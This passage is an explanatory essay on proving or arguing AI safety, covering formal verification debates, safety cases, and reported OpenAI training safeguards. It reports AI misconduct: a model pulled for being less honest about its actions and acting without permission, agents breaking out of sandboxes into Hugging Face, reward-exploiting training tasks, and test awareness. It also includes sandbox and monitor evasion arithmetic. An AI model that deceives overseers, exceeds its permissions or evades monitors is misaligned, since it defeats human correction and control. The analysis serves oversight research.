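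One reader replied to Dickson that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. This is partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues do mention such machines, and the specification for them could be little more than a list of forbidden sequences. But they also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which requires the biology that Dickson says is missing. Similarly, for a network's successor, a claim that it can't alter its own activity logs is like the list of sequences, but a claim that it will never cause harm is like the prediction about a new virus.

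Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only 37 percent for a million. The formula is a good reason to keep approval periods short, but using it requires knowing ε, which nobody can reliably estimate for a new kind of AI system.

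They suggest modelling human behaviour by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and then writing a proof that covers every case. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can make a system useless. For example, a car that must be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do may never be able to move.

They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world are possible. That may be true, but such a model might consist only of millions of weights that no one can interpret, and people would have to trust it without understanding it. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to build formal models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will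 be strong.

Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious argument for insisting on proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This is correct in principle, since one could check every state. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. The argument also applies only to the machine as modelled, and an attacker can exploit a property of the real hardware that the model leaves out.

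Dickson accepts that AI will help with finding proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and specifications. He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection. In the revised thesis, Ammann treats both as open problems. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully, and asks how an outsider could tell that a proof is about the system in question. Starting with secure software also fits Dickson's view of what formal methods do well. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

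### Safety cases

Developers of the largest models currently justify trust in them mainly with tests. They publish many of the results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Tests can miss a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators studied ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

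Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the new model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is how a developer decides today whether a successor is acceptable, by measuring its behaviour without having to prove anything about its weights.

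Some researchers want developers to set out their reasoning more fully in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable.

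On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the recommended measures:

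- Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.
- Track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further training.
- Have models from the run attack the sandbox, to find gaps before they matter.
- Store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

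The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of the model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI recommendation about models that help to train other models. Under it, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, for instance as training data or as grades, so that they can remove its influence. This would limit the damage only after someone discovers the problem. OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run.

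By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It had also stopped relying on sandboxes alone after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now also uses monitoring and alignment training, so that if one protection fails, another may still prevent harm.

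Such an argument differs from a proof most visibly in how its parts combine. Suppose tests indicate that a sandbox fails to stop 1 in 100 escape attempts, and that a monitor misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a model that can find a gap in the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the sandbox, 1 attempt in 200 gets past both. A computer can check the multiplication, but someone has to judge whether the failures are independent, and new evidence can overturn that judgement. In a formal proof, independence would be a stated assumption and every later step would follow from it. If the assumption were false, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the real system.

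A safety case can include proofs, for example that the sandbox software enforces its rules, alongside test results and expert opinion about the things nobody can specify. It therefore suits a network that trains its successor better than a proof alone does, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the developer's honesty. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed limits on ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity values OpenAI publishes come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
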